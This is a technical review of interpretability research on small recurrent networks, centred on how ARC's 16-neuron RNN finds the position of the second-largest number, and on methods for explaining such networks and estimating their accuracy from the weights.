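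The difference in size is a weak objection by itself, since 12 neurons can hold the ten maxima and the trained network has 16. A better test would be to run the trained network on many sequences and find, for each L(k), the weighted sum of its neurons that best predicts it. Poor fits would be strong evidence that the two networks work differently. Close fits would show that the information is present, though the network might not use it. To check whether it does, one could shift the hidden state along a fitted direction and see if the answer changes as expected.

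### Why the other eleven neurons matter

The explanation of the isolated group covers 85 parameters. The remaining 347 are the output weights and the weights into the other 11 neurons, most of which are densely connected.

For about half of all sequences, only these 11 neurons can preserve the position of the second-largest number. In these sequences, the second-largest number is positive and arrives before the largest. When the largest arrives, neuron 2 holds the second-largest number and neuron 4 holds the difference between the two. Neurons 6, 7 and 1 drop to zero, because the latest input is at least as large as every maximum they compare it with. These five values are the same wherever the second-largest number arrived. The five neurons receive almost nothing from the other 11, so they can't recover the position later.

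Keane observed the same thing by running the network. If the second-largest number comes first, all the neurons that Keane calls comparators go to zero when the largest arrives. Keane's other two types are wave neurons and bridge neurons.

Dense connections would be a smaller problem without ReLU. In a linear network, one could replace the neurons with weighted sums of them and often split Whh into independent parts of one or two dimensions. But ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so the only changes of coordinates it allows are relabelling the neurons and rescaling them by positive constants, and neither makes a dense matrix sparse. A direction can describe the activations of the 11 neurons between steps, but following it through the next step requires knowing which neurons are on.

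### A fit to the two largest values

In early 2026, two readers posted attempts to interpret more of M(16,10) in the comments under ARC's post. Their results are unreviewed, and both readers describe their accounts as incomplete.

One commenter studied neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8. Let M be the largest input so far, S the second-largest, and δ the number of steps since the largest arrived. The commenter found that what neuron i receives from the hidden state is approximately

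a(i,δ) · M + b(i,δ) · max(S, 0),

with coefficients that depend on the neuron and on δ. This formula fits the network's activity with an R-squared of 0.992, meaning that it accounts for 99.2% of the variation. On some subsets of the data, the figure is closer to 0.95.

For three of these neurons, the isolated subcircuit explains why such a formula should work. Neuron 7 receives the running maximum, so a = 1 and b = 0 for every δ. Neuron 6 receives the maximum without the latest input, which is S if the largest number has just arrived and M otherwise. Neuron 1 receives S if the largest number was the second-latest input and M otherwise. So with the rounded weights and at least one positive input, (a, b) is always either (1, 0) or (0, 1).

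Neuron 8 is the new part because it is one of the other 11 neurons. If it continues the chain after neuron 1, its coefficients should switch when the largest number is the third-latest input. Inspecting those coefficients could test this, since the overall fit doesn't show it.

Even with an R-squared of 0.992, the typical error is about 9% of the standard deviation of the values (the square root of 0.008). At an R-squared of 0.95, it is about 22%. Errors of this size could change the answer when two logits are close. The commenter only partly understood how the weights produce the coefficients, and didn't know how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number.

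### Keeping only the two largest inputs

Keane instead simplified the inputs by setting all but the two largest to zero, which raised the network's accuracy to 100%. (This presumably excludes the 1.1% of sequences whose second-largest number is negative, since the zeros would be larger.) The smaller numbers therefore seem to cause the network's errors by disturbing the hidden state's information about the two largest.

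This simplification also makes the network much easier to analyse. There are 90 ways to place the largest and second-largest numbers among ten positions. The network's answer doesn't depend on the overall scale of the inputs, so for each placement only the ratio of the two numbers matters. That leaves 90 line segments to check, each with a ratio running from 0 to 1, instead of a sphere in ten-dimensional space. Checking every region on these segments may well be practical, because Keane found that neurons switch on or off relatively rarely as the two numbers change in size and position.

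However, the simplified network differs slightly from the one that needs explaining. An account of how it handles two numbers and eight zeros would leave out the interference that produces the 4.7% error rate.

### Position as an angle

Keane found that the hidden state follows a spiral after a number arrives, and that the output weights convert the state's angle into scores for the ten positions.

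As an invented example, suppose that every step turns the hidden state by 30 degrees in some plane, and that row k of Woh points along the angle 30 × (9 − k) in the same plane. A number that arrives at position 6 goes through three more steps, so its arrow ends at 90 degrees, along row 6. If the arrow has length r, position 6 gets a score of r, while positions 5 and 7 get r × cos 30°, or about 0.87r. A larger number makes the arrow longer but doesn't change its angle. Hidden neurons can't be negative, but weighted sums of them can, so the arrow can point in any direction in the plane.

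The network also has to tell the two largest numbers apart. Suppose they are at positions 2 and 7. If the largest is at position 2, the answer is 7, and if it is at position 7, the answer is 2. Keane found that the final hidden states in two such cases are very similar, and that the difference between them is close to

f(position of the largest) − f(position of the second-largest),

where f assigns one fixed vector to each position. This offset is about a quarter as large as the main spiral. It lowers the score at the largest number's position and raises the score at the second-largest's. If the formula is accurate, ten vectors replace a separate offset for each of the 45 pairs of positions. The offset varies mainly in about two dimensions and roughly forms a spiral too.

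This kind of code would help explain why removing almost any neuron hurts the network's performance so much. If many neurons contribute to the plane, removing one changes the angle at every position.

Keane also reports that the spiral and the offset lie in the same low-dimensional part of the hidden state. Their main directions match with cosines of 0.92 and 0.67, where 1 would be perfect alignment. The second match is fairly loose, since a cosine of 0.67 is an angle of about 48 degrees. Rescaling the neurons would change both figures.

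### One linear map for each arrangement

In a later comment, Keane used activation patterns to make the account more exact. The pattern after a large number arrives turned out to be quite stable, so Keane recorded which neurons were on at each step and multiplied out the remaining steps. This gives

h(final) = Φ h(after the second number),

where Φ is a fixed matrix for each arrangement of the two numbers. This is the usual formula for a linear region, applied to the simplified inputs.

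Multiplying Φ by Woh gives maps from the hidden state to the logits, and Keane found that these maps effectively have two or three dimensions. Three dimensions account for 94–98% of the variation in the logits when the largest number comes first, and a single dimension accounts for 87–93% when the second-largest comes first.

Some of this simplicity comes from the inputs. With two nonzero numbers at fixed positions, the final state within a region is a sum of two fixed vectors, each multiplied by one of the numbers, so it can vary in at most two dimensions, however complicated the network is. The maps act on all 16 neurons, so their low dimension is evidence about the weights. But each of the 90 arrangements has its own map, so the network may not have a single simple mechanism even though each map is simple.

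The order of the two numbers also affects how the maps stretch the hidden state. Keane measured the spectral radius of Φ, the largest factor by which the matrix scales the state along any of its eigenvectors. The radius is 0.76 to 1.05 when the largest number comes first and 1.37 to 2.91 when it comes second. Keane concluded that the dynamics are quite different in the two cases, but had earlier found that the main spiral has the same shape in both. These findings could be compatible, since the network may never reach the states that Φ stretches most, but Keane's comments don't show that they are.

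### Networks that store sequences by magnitude

Looking for feature directions means assuming that networks represent quantities as weighted sums of neurons. According to the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, this is how networks represent everything they compute with. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) describes small recurrent networks that seem to be an exception.

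The networks were gated recurrent units (GRUs), whose adjustable gates control how much of the old hidden state to keep at each step. Each network was trained to read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and then repeat them in order. While repeating them, it received each symbol it produced as its next input.

The natural linear solution would give each position its own set of directions, or subspace. Csordás and colleagues propose that the smallest networks instead store all the symbols in the same space at different magnitudes. They call this an onion representation and illustrate it with a toy model in which each symbol has 0.4 times the magnitude of the one before. After the symbols b, d, a, its memory is

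b + 0.4d + 0.16a,

where each letter stands for that symbol's vector. The b is largest, so the model outputs b. It then receives b as input and subtracts it, which leaves d as the largest. All the later symbols together never add up to more than 0.67 times the current one, so they can't drown it out. No direction isolates the second position, because d would have the same direction in any position.

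To test this in trained networks, Csordás and colleagues edited the final hidden state to replace stored symbols and checked whether the network then produced exactly the intended sequence. The table gives the accuracy of each type of edit, averaged over five training runs.

| Hidden neurons | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's accuracy without edits | 95% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
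| Separate subspace for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Separate subspace for each pair of neighbouring symbols | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Same vectors scaled by position | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The linear edits fail completely in the two smallest networks, where scaling works well. Csordás and colleagues suggest that these networks have too few dimensions to store symbols linearly. Giving every symbol in every position its own direction would require nearly 300 directions in a 64-dimensional space, while the onion representation needs only 30, used at different magnitudes.

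The scaling edit's success is not conclusive by itself, because the edit also works in the large networks, which do have a separate subspace for each position. The failure of the linear edits in the small networks is better evidence. Those edits could have failed just because the method for finding subspaces was too weak, but the edit for pairs of neighbouring symbols worked 95% of the time in 64-neuron networks that Csordás and colleagues trained without feeding the outputs back in as inputs.

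The scaling edit gives each neuron its own rate of decay, so a symbol's vector can change direction as well as shrink from one position to the next, though the name "onion" suggests mainly a change in magnitude.

Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, found such turning in a different gated network, which has 128 hidden neurons in its encoder and repeats English words one speech sound at a time. Sounds later in a word changed the hidden state less, as the onion account predicts. But the further apart two positions were, the less similar the directions in which the same sound changed the state.

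Momeni and colleagues therefore proposed a spiral, in which a sound's vector shrinks and rotates by an angle proportional to the sound's position. Edits based on the spiral worked better than edits based on the onion or separate subspaces, and a control experiment indicated that the improvement came from the rotation, not the extra parameters. Edits failed more often if the new word broke the sound patterns of English, so the code also depends on what the network learned to repeat.

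High accuracy from a flexible edit can be misleading. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports that edits using non-linear maps were near-perfectly accurate throughout a network's training, while the accuracy of linear edits stayed closer to the network's own. Even the linear edits sometimes did better than the network, which suggests that the maps had partly learned the task instead of revealing how the network did it. The onion edit is less prone to this problem because its scale at each position must follow a simple formula. When Csordás and colleagues fixed the parameters that control the decay, the edit's accuracy in the 64-neuron networks fell from 87% to 21%.

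M(16,10) probably doesn't use an onion, even though it is much smaller than any of these networks. It gives its answer in one step from the final hidden state, so it can't subtract one item before reading the next. Csordás and colleagues found that networks without this kind of feedback didn't learn onions. An angle can indicate a position in M(16,10), which fits Keane's account, but the overall size of the hidden state can't, because it grows and shrinks with the inputs.

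Each logit is a weighted sum of the final hidden neurons, so directions are guaranteed to matter at the last step, but not earlier in the sequence. The 11 densely connected neurons could hold the second-largest number's position in a form that becomes a direction only after several more rounds of ReLU. A search for weighted sums at an intermediate step would then miss it.

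## Other methods for taking small recurrent networks apart

ARC found the isolated group of neurons in M(16,10) by reading the weights. Other researchers start from the states a network settles into, the effect of silencing neurons, discrete values hidden in its activity, or the way it is trained. Their results bear on whether small, self-contained groups like this are common or ARC was lucky to find one.

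### States where the network comes to rest

Neuroscientists who use RNNs as models of the brain often picture the hidden state as a point that moves through space once per step. They look for fixed points, which are states the network stays in while its input is constant. Sussillo and Barak introduced this analysis in *Opening the black box* (2013), which also covers slow points, where the state barely moves.

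*Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) sets out the search. Let F(h) be the state that follows h when the input is zero, and let N be the number of neurons. The quantity

q(h) = |h − F(h)|² / N

is zero exactly at a fixed point. A computer starts from a state that the network visits during its task and adjusts h, leaving the weights alone, until q is as small as possible. It repeats this from many starting states.

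The next step is to linearize the network around a fixed point h*. A small displacement u from h* becomes about Ju after one step, where J is the Jacobian, a matrix whose entries measure how strongly each neuron's next value responds to each neuron's present value. In a ReLU network without biases, J is Whh with the rows of switched-off neurons set to zero. Displacements shrink along directions where J has an eigenvalue smaller than 1 in magnitude and grow where it is larger. The network can store a quantity indefinitely along a direction whose eigenvalue is exactly 1.

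One of Sussillo and Barak's examples is a 3-bit flip-flop, a network that must remember three signs and change one only in response to a pulse. The signs have eight combinations, so the network needs at least eight stable states. Even the one-bit version needs two, and *Learning reveals invisible structure in low-rank RNNs* (2026) points out that a linear network can't have them. In another common test, a network receives two streams of evidence, motion and colour, and must add up one and ignore the other. In an ordinary RNN trained on this task, *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021) found a leading eigenvalue of 1 whichever stream was relevant, as storing a running total requires.

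The same calculation works on ARC's isolated group. With the rounded weights and zero input, a state in which neurons 2, 6, 7 and 1 all hold m and neuron 4 holds zero stays the same from one step to the next, for any m that isn't negative. These states form a half-line of fixed points, one for every possible running maximum. For positive m, J has one eigenvalue of 1 and four of 0, so the group keeps one quantity and soon loses everything else. A fixed-point search on these five neurons would have revealed the stored maximum without anyone working out the algebra. In the trained network the weights are only close to 1, which would probably turn the half-line into slow points. If neuron 2 kept 98% of its value at each step, it would lose about a sixth of the maximum over nine steps.

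Fixed points can't explain how the network stores positions, because a state that has stopped moving looks the same however long ago it stopped. The network must store positions in a state that keeps changing, which fits the spiral Keane described.

*Data-driven reduced modeling of neural dynamics*, which proposes a rival method, lists three weaknesses of the standard analysis. Researchers decide subjectively how slow a point must be to count as "slow", linear approximations aren't valid around slow points, and even around a fixed point they can't cover a region that contains several fixed points or a closed orbit. The third objection applies fully to networks like ARC's, but the second is weaker for them because they are exactly linear until a neuron switches on or off.

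### Kick neurons in networks that imitate random processes

A hidden Markov model (HMM) is a random process with a few hidden states. At each step it produces an output, with probabilities that depend on its current state, and then either stays in that state or moves to another. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025), Torre, Viscione and colleagues trained RNNs to generate sequences with the same statistics as HMM outputs.

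These networks use the same update rule as ARC's, with ReLU and no biases, according to their published equation. The analyzed networks have 150 hidden neurons, 100 inputs and three outputs, for a total of 37,950 weights. The inputs are Gaussian noise, so they contain no information about what to produce. Because no single output sequence is correct, the loss compares batches of generated sequences with batches from the HMM.

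The simplest target has two states and a 5% chance of switching between them at each step, so it stays in a state for 20 steps on average. Each state has its own most likely output, which it produces 99% of the time. Torre and colleagues also used chains of three, four and five states, a three-state model in which every state can lead to every other, and a four-state ring.

Without noise, the trained networks settled into a single fixed point from every random starting state, although one might expect a fixed point for each state of the HMM, as a flip-flop has for each memory. With noise, the hidden state travelled around a closed loop, always in the same direction. This pattern emerged abruptly during training. At first the network simply settled, then it became unstable, and the loop appeared as the loss fell for a second time.

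Linearizing around the lone fixed point explained little, so Torre and colleagues mapped the loop by starting many short runs from each place and counting the steps until the favoured output changed:

- In clusters, this takes more than eight steps on average. The state lingers, and different noise sends it along different paths.
- In kick-zones, it takes between two and eight steps. A few directions are unstable here and push the state away from the cluster.
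- In transitions, it takes fewer than two steps. The state moves to the next cluster in almost the same way whatever the noise does.

In the network trained on the two-state HMM, two groups of three neurons match this map closely. Torre and colleagues call them kick neurons. Their values before ReLU are strongly negative in the cluster they help the state leave, near zero in the kick-zone and positive during the transition, so a little extra noise in the kick-zone can switch them on. Neurons in the same group excite one another and inhibit the other group, and each group starts transitions in one direction.

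Two larger populations, about 70 neurons in all, accumulate the noise. Each population excites itself and one group of kick neurons, and inhibits the other population and the other group. Noise builds up slowly in a population until it pushes the kick neurons past zero, then the network switches quickly.

To test this account, Torre and colleagues ran the network from the same starting states with the same noise, with and without an intervention. Silencing the kick neurons, or removing the noise that reached them through the matching population, trapped the state in its cluster. Doubling either the kick neurons' activity or this noise made the state overshoot the opposite cluster. The network still switched when they manipulated neurons outside the noise-accumulating populations as a control. These interventions are good evidence that the kick neurons cause the transitions, whereas their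 activity alone could have been a side effect.

Torre and colleagues report that the size of the loop grows linearly with the variance of the noise. But their equation has no biases, and without biases the hidden state scales with the inputs, as in ARC's networks, so the loop's size should be proportional to the standard deviation of the noise. They tested variances from 0.1 to 4. Over that range, the loop should grow about sixfold if its size is proportional to the standard deviation, and 40-fold if it is proportional to the variance. Perhaps the trained networks had biases that the equation omits, or perhaps the trend only looked linear.

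They also describe the switching as nearly periodic. The two-state HMM isn't periodic, because its chance of switching at each step is 5% no matter how long it has been in its current state. Three of their four measures of success cover only single outputs or neighbouring pairs, which can match even if the lengths of time spent in each state don't. A histogram of those lengths would show how closely the network imitates the HMM.

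Although the parts of this network have clear roles, the kick neurons are not an isolated group in ARC's sense, because they depend on strong signals from the noise-accumulating populations. Adding those populations would make a group of about 76 neurons, half the network, which would count as isolated only if the other half sent it almost no signal. Torre and colleagues didn't test for that. In the three-state model where all states connect, they found three copies of the same circuit, but each copy's kick group also excites itself and inhibits the others.

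### Silencing neurons for a few steps at a time

Removing a neuron for a whole sequence shows that it matters but not when. *MechInterp for Recurrent Computation*, a contribution to the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, combines two tools to find out when. Windowed ablation silences neurons for a limited number of steps and then lets them recover. The Jacobian, calculated at each step along the hidden state's actual path, gives the effective connections at that step.

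ARC's five neurons show why the window matters. Take again the inputs 0.5, 1.2, −0.3 and 0.9, and set neuron 4 to zero just after one of them. With the rounded weights, the results are as follows:

| Neuron 4 set to zero after | Its value before that | Neuron 2 at the end | Final state of the five neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.2 | unchanged |
| 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | wrong |
| −0.3 | 0 | 1.2 | unchanged |
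| 0.9 | 0 | 1.2 | unchanged |

Neuron 4 is necessary at only one step, when it holds the increase to the new maximum and neuron 2 hasn't yet received it. If neuron 4 is silenced at that step, the group's maximum stays at 0.9 instead of rising to 1.2. Silencing it at any of the other three steps doesn't change the final result. The weights alone don't show this difference, because the weight from neuron 4 to neuron 2 is +1 at every step.

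*Time-Resolved Circuit Discovery in RNNs via Windowed Causal Interventions and Local Linearization*, an abstract that seems to describe an earlier version of the method, reports a test on a flip-flop task whose rules depend on context. Each neuron in the network could either excite all its targets or inhibit all of them. When the context changed, the circuit that held the memory did not change, while a separate gating circuit rearranged its effective connections. In a second test, where the network had to infer the hidden state of a hidden Markov model, the circuits the method identified performed as well as the full network.

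The ICML version reports high precision on artificial tasks whose mechanisms the researchers already knew. It also applies the method to networks built to resemble part of the mouse visual system, and finds that a class of inhibitory neurons called VIP cells takes part in processing unexpected images. The artificial tasks are stronger evidence that the method works, because the correct circuit is known. But they can't show how often trained networks contain separable circuits, because choosing a task with a known circuit guarantees that there is one to find.

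Still, the approach suggests that temporarily isolated groups of neurons may be more common than permanently isolated ones. A neuron at zero sends no signal, so each activation pattern cuts some connections for one step. The 11 densely connected neurons of M(16,10) might split into separate groups during some steps, even though the full matrix doesn't divide. But these groups would depend on the input, and finding them separately for each activation pattern would be brute force again.

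*Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation* (2026) accounts for time without running the network on inputs. A signal that arrives two steps before the end must pass through the recurrent connections twice to affect the output, so one can sort the routes through a network by length. In M(16,10), the first number passes through Whh nine times and the last not at all. Unlike the Jacobian, these routes follow from the weights alone, which suits ARC's rule against generalising from examples. But they leave out which neurons are on, which is most of the difficulty with a ReLU network.

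### Turning the network into a program

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, describe a system called MIPS that trains an RNN on a task and converts it into Python code without human help. It works in four steps:

1. It searches for the smallest network that reaches 100% accuracy on the task.
2. It changes the coordinates of the hidden state to make the weights as simple as possible, and rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.
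3. It runs the network and looks for hidden states that form tight clusters or a regular grid, then gives each one a label made of bits or whole numbers.
4. It lists how the labels change from step to step and searches for the shortest formula that reproduces the list.

In a one-dimensional example of the third step, if a neuron takes only the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, the gaps between them are all multiples of 1.5, so the values can stand for 1, 2, 4 and 5.

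Michaud and colleagues tried this on 62 tasks with lists of bits or integers, and MIPS produced a fully correct program for 32. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest model, solved 30 from examples of inputs and outputs. MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo didn't, and neither solved 19 of the tasks. One of the programs MIPS produced adds two binary numbers by keeping a carry bit, as people do on paper. Michaud and colleagues used a verification tool to prove that this program adds any two binary numbers correctly. The proof covers only the program, and the evidence that the network does the same thing still comes from running the network.

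All 30 failures were on tasks that a network had learned, because Michaud and colleagues dropped every task on which no network reached 100% accuracy. They identify two main causes. In some networks, noise and nonlinearity blurred the grid, so the list of labels contained a few wrong integers and no formula fitted. Others stored information in continuous quantities, so there were no discrete states to find. The task of finding the most frequent number in a list failed for the second reason.

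MIPS also extracted no program for the running maximum, although ARC's neurons 2 and 4 compute it with five large weights and GPT-4 Turbo wrote a program for it. Michaud and colleagues don't give the cause for this task, but the formula search may have contributed. It tried formulas of up to six symbols, and its operations included the absolute value but neither the maximum nor ReLU. The maximum of a and b can be written with an absolute value as (a + b + |a − b|)/2, but that is too long. The shorter formula b + ReLU(a − b) has exactly six symbols in MIPS's notation, but it needs ReLU, which the search lacked.

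M(16,10) would be even harder. Its inputs are real numbers, so its hidden states don't form a finite set, and Michaud and colleagues' second cause of failure applies. They suggest adding floating-point variables to fix this. A program for the second argmax would need two such variables for the sizes and two integers for the positions.

Their results also show that isolation can depend on the choice of coordinates. One network learned to add up the last five numbers. Without the simplifying step, MIPS produced a program with five variables that all depend on one another, directly or through others. ARC's search would find no isolated group in it except the whole set. After the change of coordinates, the program is a simple queue:

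- a takes the new input;
- b takes the old a, c the old b, d the old c and e the old d;
- the output is a + b + c + d + e.

Now a is isolated, as are a and b together, a, b and c together, and so on. Both programs give the same outputs. MIPS can choose coordinates this freely because its networks don't have to apply ReLU directly to the hidden state, whereas M(16,10) allows only relabelling and rescaling. The isolated group that ARC found is therefore a property of the trained network. But the lack of isolation among the other 11 neurons doesn't prove that their computation has no simple parts, since those parts might be visible only in coordinates that ReLU rules out.

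### Training for few connections

The last approach simplifies the network before anyone tries to explain it. During training, one adds a penalty for every nonzero weight, then deletes the weights that end up close to zero, checks that the network still does its task, and removes neurons that no longer affect the output. Ordinary weight decay, which ARC used, shrinks weights but rarely removes them.

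Once every connection that plays no part is removed, a small network trained on a logical task can be simple enough to draw as a circuit diagram. Suppose the task is to output −1, −1, 1 over and over. The cycle has three stages, so two on-off values, A and B, are enough to track it. At each step the network outputs 1 if B is on and −1 if it is off. At the next step, A is on if A and B were equal, and B is on if A was off; otherwise each is off. Starting with A on and B off, the network outputs −1, −1, 1 and returns to its starting state. A reader can check the whole explanation in three lines.

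Most recent work on this idea concerns transformers. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models trained with nearly all their weights forced to zero. For a set of simple tasks, the smallest circuits that could do them were on average about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a similar loss. Deleting a circuit while keeping the rest of the model severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

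A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models have identifiable roles, unlike the weights in dense models, including the small language model Pythia-70m. This suggests that the interpretable structure comes from sparsity and that researchers wouldn't find it in just any model by looking more closely.

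Sparse networks provide only limited evidence about networks trained without pressure toward sparsity. Like ARC's handcrafted models, they show that a tidy solution exists, but a dense network may not use it. The 2025 work on sparse transformers addresses this problem with "bridges", linear maps trained to convert between the internal states of a sparse model and those of an existing dense one. If the models still predict well after layers are swapped between them, the sparse circuit may reveal something about the dense model. However, because the bridges are also trained, they could perform some of the computation themselves.

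There is also reason to expect tangled neurons in small recurrent networks, because networks with more features than neurons tend to store the features in overlapping directions. *Temporal superposition and feature geometry of RNNs under memory demands* (Sharma, Proca and colleagues, 2026) studies how the need to remember adds to the pressure to overlap them. M(16,10) has to track two sizes and two positions for up to ten steps with 16 neurons, while more numbers arrive. Even so, most of the weights into its five isolated neurons are close to zero, without any penalty designed to remove them. Some sparsity can therefore arise by itself, at least for a part of the task as simple as the running maximum.

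### A picture, a program or a number

The four methods produce different kinds of explanation:

| Method | What it yields | What it found about separate groups |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed points and linearization | A picture of how the state moves, with eigenvalues | Groups with distinct roles in Torre and colleagues' networks, but strongly connected |
| Ablation in time windows | A series of pictures, one for each stretch of steps | Some circuits separate only at certain moments |
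| MIPS | A program | Separate variables, often only after a change of coordinates |
| Training for sparsity | A circuit diagram | Small circuits by design |

None of these studies counted groups that are isolated in ARC's sense across many trained networks, so we don't know how common they are. A cluster of neurons with a shared role is not necessarily isolated. Specialised neurons seem fairly common, but researchers have reliably found neurons that are unaffected by the rest of the network only in networks they built or trained to have them.

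All four methods use numbers as checks, such as an eigenvalue or the damage from an ablation, but none estimates from the weights how often a network is wrong. MIPS comes closest to a complete account because it produces a program, and one can prove things about a program. But it accepts only networks that make no errors in testing, and a correct program for the second argmax would not explain the 4.7% of sequences on which M(16,10) fails.

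## From a partial account of the neurons to a prediction of accuracy

The accuracy of M(16,10) is the chance that the right position has the highest of the ten logits. Each logit is a weighted sum of all 16 final neurons, and ARC has formulas for only five of those neurons.

Suppose someone could see the exact final values of those five neurons and had to name the position of the second-largest number. By a rough calculation, the best possible guesses would be right only about 19% of the time:

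- If the largest number came last (10% of sequences), the values don't show where the second-largest was, and a guess is right one time in nine.
- If the largest number came second or third from the end (20%), a guess is right two times in nine.
- Otherwise (70%), the values give the sizes of the largest number and the latest input. These show how likely the latest input is to be the second-largest, and the best guess is right about 20% of the time.

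Unexplained neurons help raise the network's accuracy from there to 95.3%. ARC names three obstacles to a full account: most of the other 11 neurons are densely connected, most of the trained neurons have no known counterpart in the handcrafted model, and the analysis does not account for its approximation error.

### What the five formulas leave out

An estimator with no formula for a neuron can use a default, such as treating the neuron's value as random noise with a mean and spread computed from the weights. This is reasonable for a neuron that matters little. But in M(16,10), the 11 neurons outside the isolated group hold most of the information about where the second-largest number arrived. If the estimator treats their contribution to the logits as noise unrelated to that position, its accuracy estimate can't rise much above 19%.

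The handcrafted model doesn't fill this gap. Its 99% accuracy is 3.7 percentage points too high as an estimate for the trained network, and about 33 random runs would give an equally good estimate on average. The 99% figure also doesn't depend on the trained network's weights, so it would stay the same if someone damaged them.

If the neurons of the two models could be matched, one could write the trained weights as the handcrafted weights plus corrections, and estimate how much the corrections reduce accuracy. But the handcrafted model has six more neurons than the trained one, so a match would have to pair some handcrafted neurons with weighted sums of trained neurons.

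### How small errors build up

The third problem would remain even if every neuron had a formula, because ARC's formulas rely on rounded weights.

As an invented example, suppose the four weights among neurons 2 and 4 have size 0.98 instead of 1. At each step, the stored maximum then becomes the larger of the new input and 98% of the old stored value. If the first input is 2.0 and all the later ones are much smaller, the stored value shrinks as follows:

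| Steps since 2.0 arrived | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored maximum | 2.00 | 1.96 | 1.88 | 1.81 | 1.74 | 1.67 |

After nine steps, about 83% is left, so 2.0 has shrunk to about 1.67. If the last input is 1.7, neuron 4 should stay at zero because 1.7 is smaller than 2.0. Instead it ends at about 0.03, because 1.7 is larger than 1.67. A positive value in neuron 4 is the group's signal that the latest input is the largest. This false signal counts against the right answer, which is position 9, where 1.7 arrived.

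With a leak of 2% per step and ten Gaussian inputs, the second-largest number would arrive after the largest and still register as a new maximum in about 6% of sequences. The real network is wrong on only 4.7%, so the leak could change an accuracy estimate by more than the network's whole error rate.

Errors also grow when a neuron's inputs largely cancel. Neuron 1 receives the sum of neurons 2, 4 and 6, minus neuron 7. After the inputs 0.5, 1.2 and −0.3, this is 1.2 + 0 + 0.8 − 1.5 = 0.5. If the weight from neuron 7 were −0.97 instead of −1, the result would be 0.545, so a 3% error in one weight causes a 9% error in the result. If the third input were −2, neurons 6 and 7 would be larger and the same weight error would cause a 19% error.

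Adding up such errors isn't enough to predict accuracy, because training adjusted all the weights together. If the stored maximum does leak, other neurons may compensate, so correcting the leak alone could make the network worse. Also, an error changes the answer only when the two highest logits are close. Deriving the 95.3% accuracy from the formulas would require knowing how often the combined error exceeds the gap between those logits.

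ARC expects that a competitive estimate for M(16,10) would have to combine this kind of feature analysis with the symmetry-based checking that worked for M(4,3), and that an algorithm would have to perform most of the steps.

### The challenge for M(16,10)

ARC has issued a public challenge to design a method that mechanistically estimates the accuracy of M(16,10) and matches random sampling in mean squared error for a given amount of computation. ARC would average the error either over copies of the network with enough added noise to change their accuracy significantly, or over networks trained from different random seeds, such as the five in AlgZoo. The second option is better but takes more computation.

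One good estimate wouldn't show that a method works, because it is easy to get one by chance or by adjusting the method until it gives the known answer. For example, a method that always outputs 95% is off by only 0.3 points on M(16,10), and random sampling would need about 5,000 runs to be that accurate. But if three noisy copies of M(16,10) had accuracies of 60%, 75% and 88%, the same method would do only about as well across them as random sampling with three runs per copy.

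Each test also covers a weakness in the other. Noisy copies share the original network's structure, so someone could work it out by hand once and reuse it. With new seeds, the method has to find the structure again each time, but networks trained the same way may all have similar accuracies. If the five networks were all about one point away from 95%, the constant answer of 95% would be as accurate as an estimate from roughly 450 random runs.

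As of early October 2026, there is no known public claim to have met the challenge. The closest attempts are the two in the forum thread under ARC's announcement. After Keane described the spiral code for positions, a commenter asked for a mechanistic estimate of the accuracy based on it, which would mean deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them in runs. The commenter added that Keane seemed to be getting close.

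Keane responded with the linear maps for each arrangement of the two largest numbers, but doubted that they fully met the request in the reply. They didn't yet, because they depend on activation patterns that Keane recorded by running the network. It may be possible to derive those patterns from the weights, but the maps would still leave out the effect of the other eight inputs, which Keane had set to zero.

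The June 2026 update by a researcher at ARC explicitly rules out the shortcut of roughly calculating how the hidden state is distributed after five inputs, drawing a hundred states from that distribution and seeing what the network does with them. Even when the distribution comes from the weights, a correlation seen in those draws doesn't count as deduced.

### Passing summary statistics through the layers

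ARC has a method that uses no samples, though it was developed for a different kind of network. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (May 2026) estimates the average output of one particular multilayer perceptron (MLP) over Gaussian inputs. An MLP passes its input through a series of layers, each with its own weight matrix and activation function. In the paper, every layer has n neurons, and the weights are drawn independently from a Gaussian with variance 2/n.

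The method is called cumulant propagation. Cumulants are numbers that summarise a probability distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Those of third and higher order are zero for a Gaussian distribution, so they measure how far a distribution is from one. The method follows the cumulants through the network up to some maximum order K. For K = 2 the steps are:

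1. Start with the inputs, which have mean 0, variance 1 and no correlation.
2. Multiply by the layer's weight matrix W. A list of means μ becomes Wμ, and a covariance matrix Σ becomes WΣWᵀ. This step is exact.
3. Apply ReLU. Treat each neuron's value as Gaussian, and calculate the mean and variance that remain after ReLU. For each pair of neurons, multiply their covariance by the chance that the first is positive and the chance that the second is positive.
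4. Repeat the second and third steps for each layer, and return the means at the output.

Errors enter at the third step. For two neurons with mean 0, variance 1 and covariance 0.2 before ReLU, the rule gives a covariance of 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05 after ReLU, while the exact value for Gaussian neurons is 0.053. With a covariance of 0.9 before ReLU, the rule gives 0.225 and the exact value is 0.296. The approximation is good when different neurons are nearly independent, as they are in a wide random network, because a typical covariance there shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

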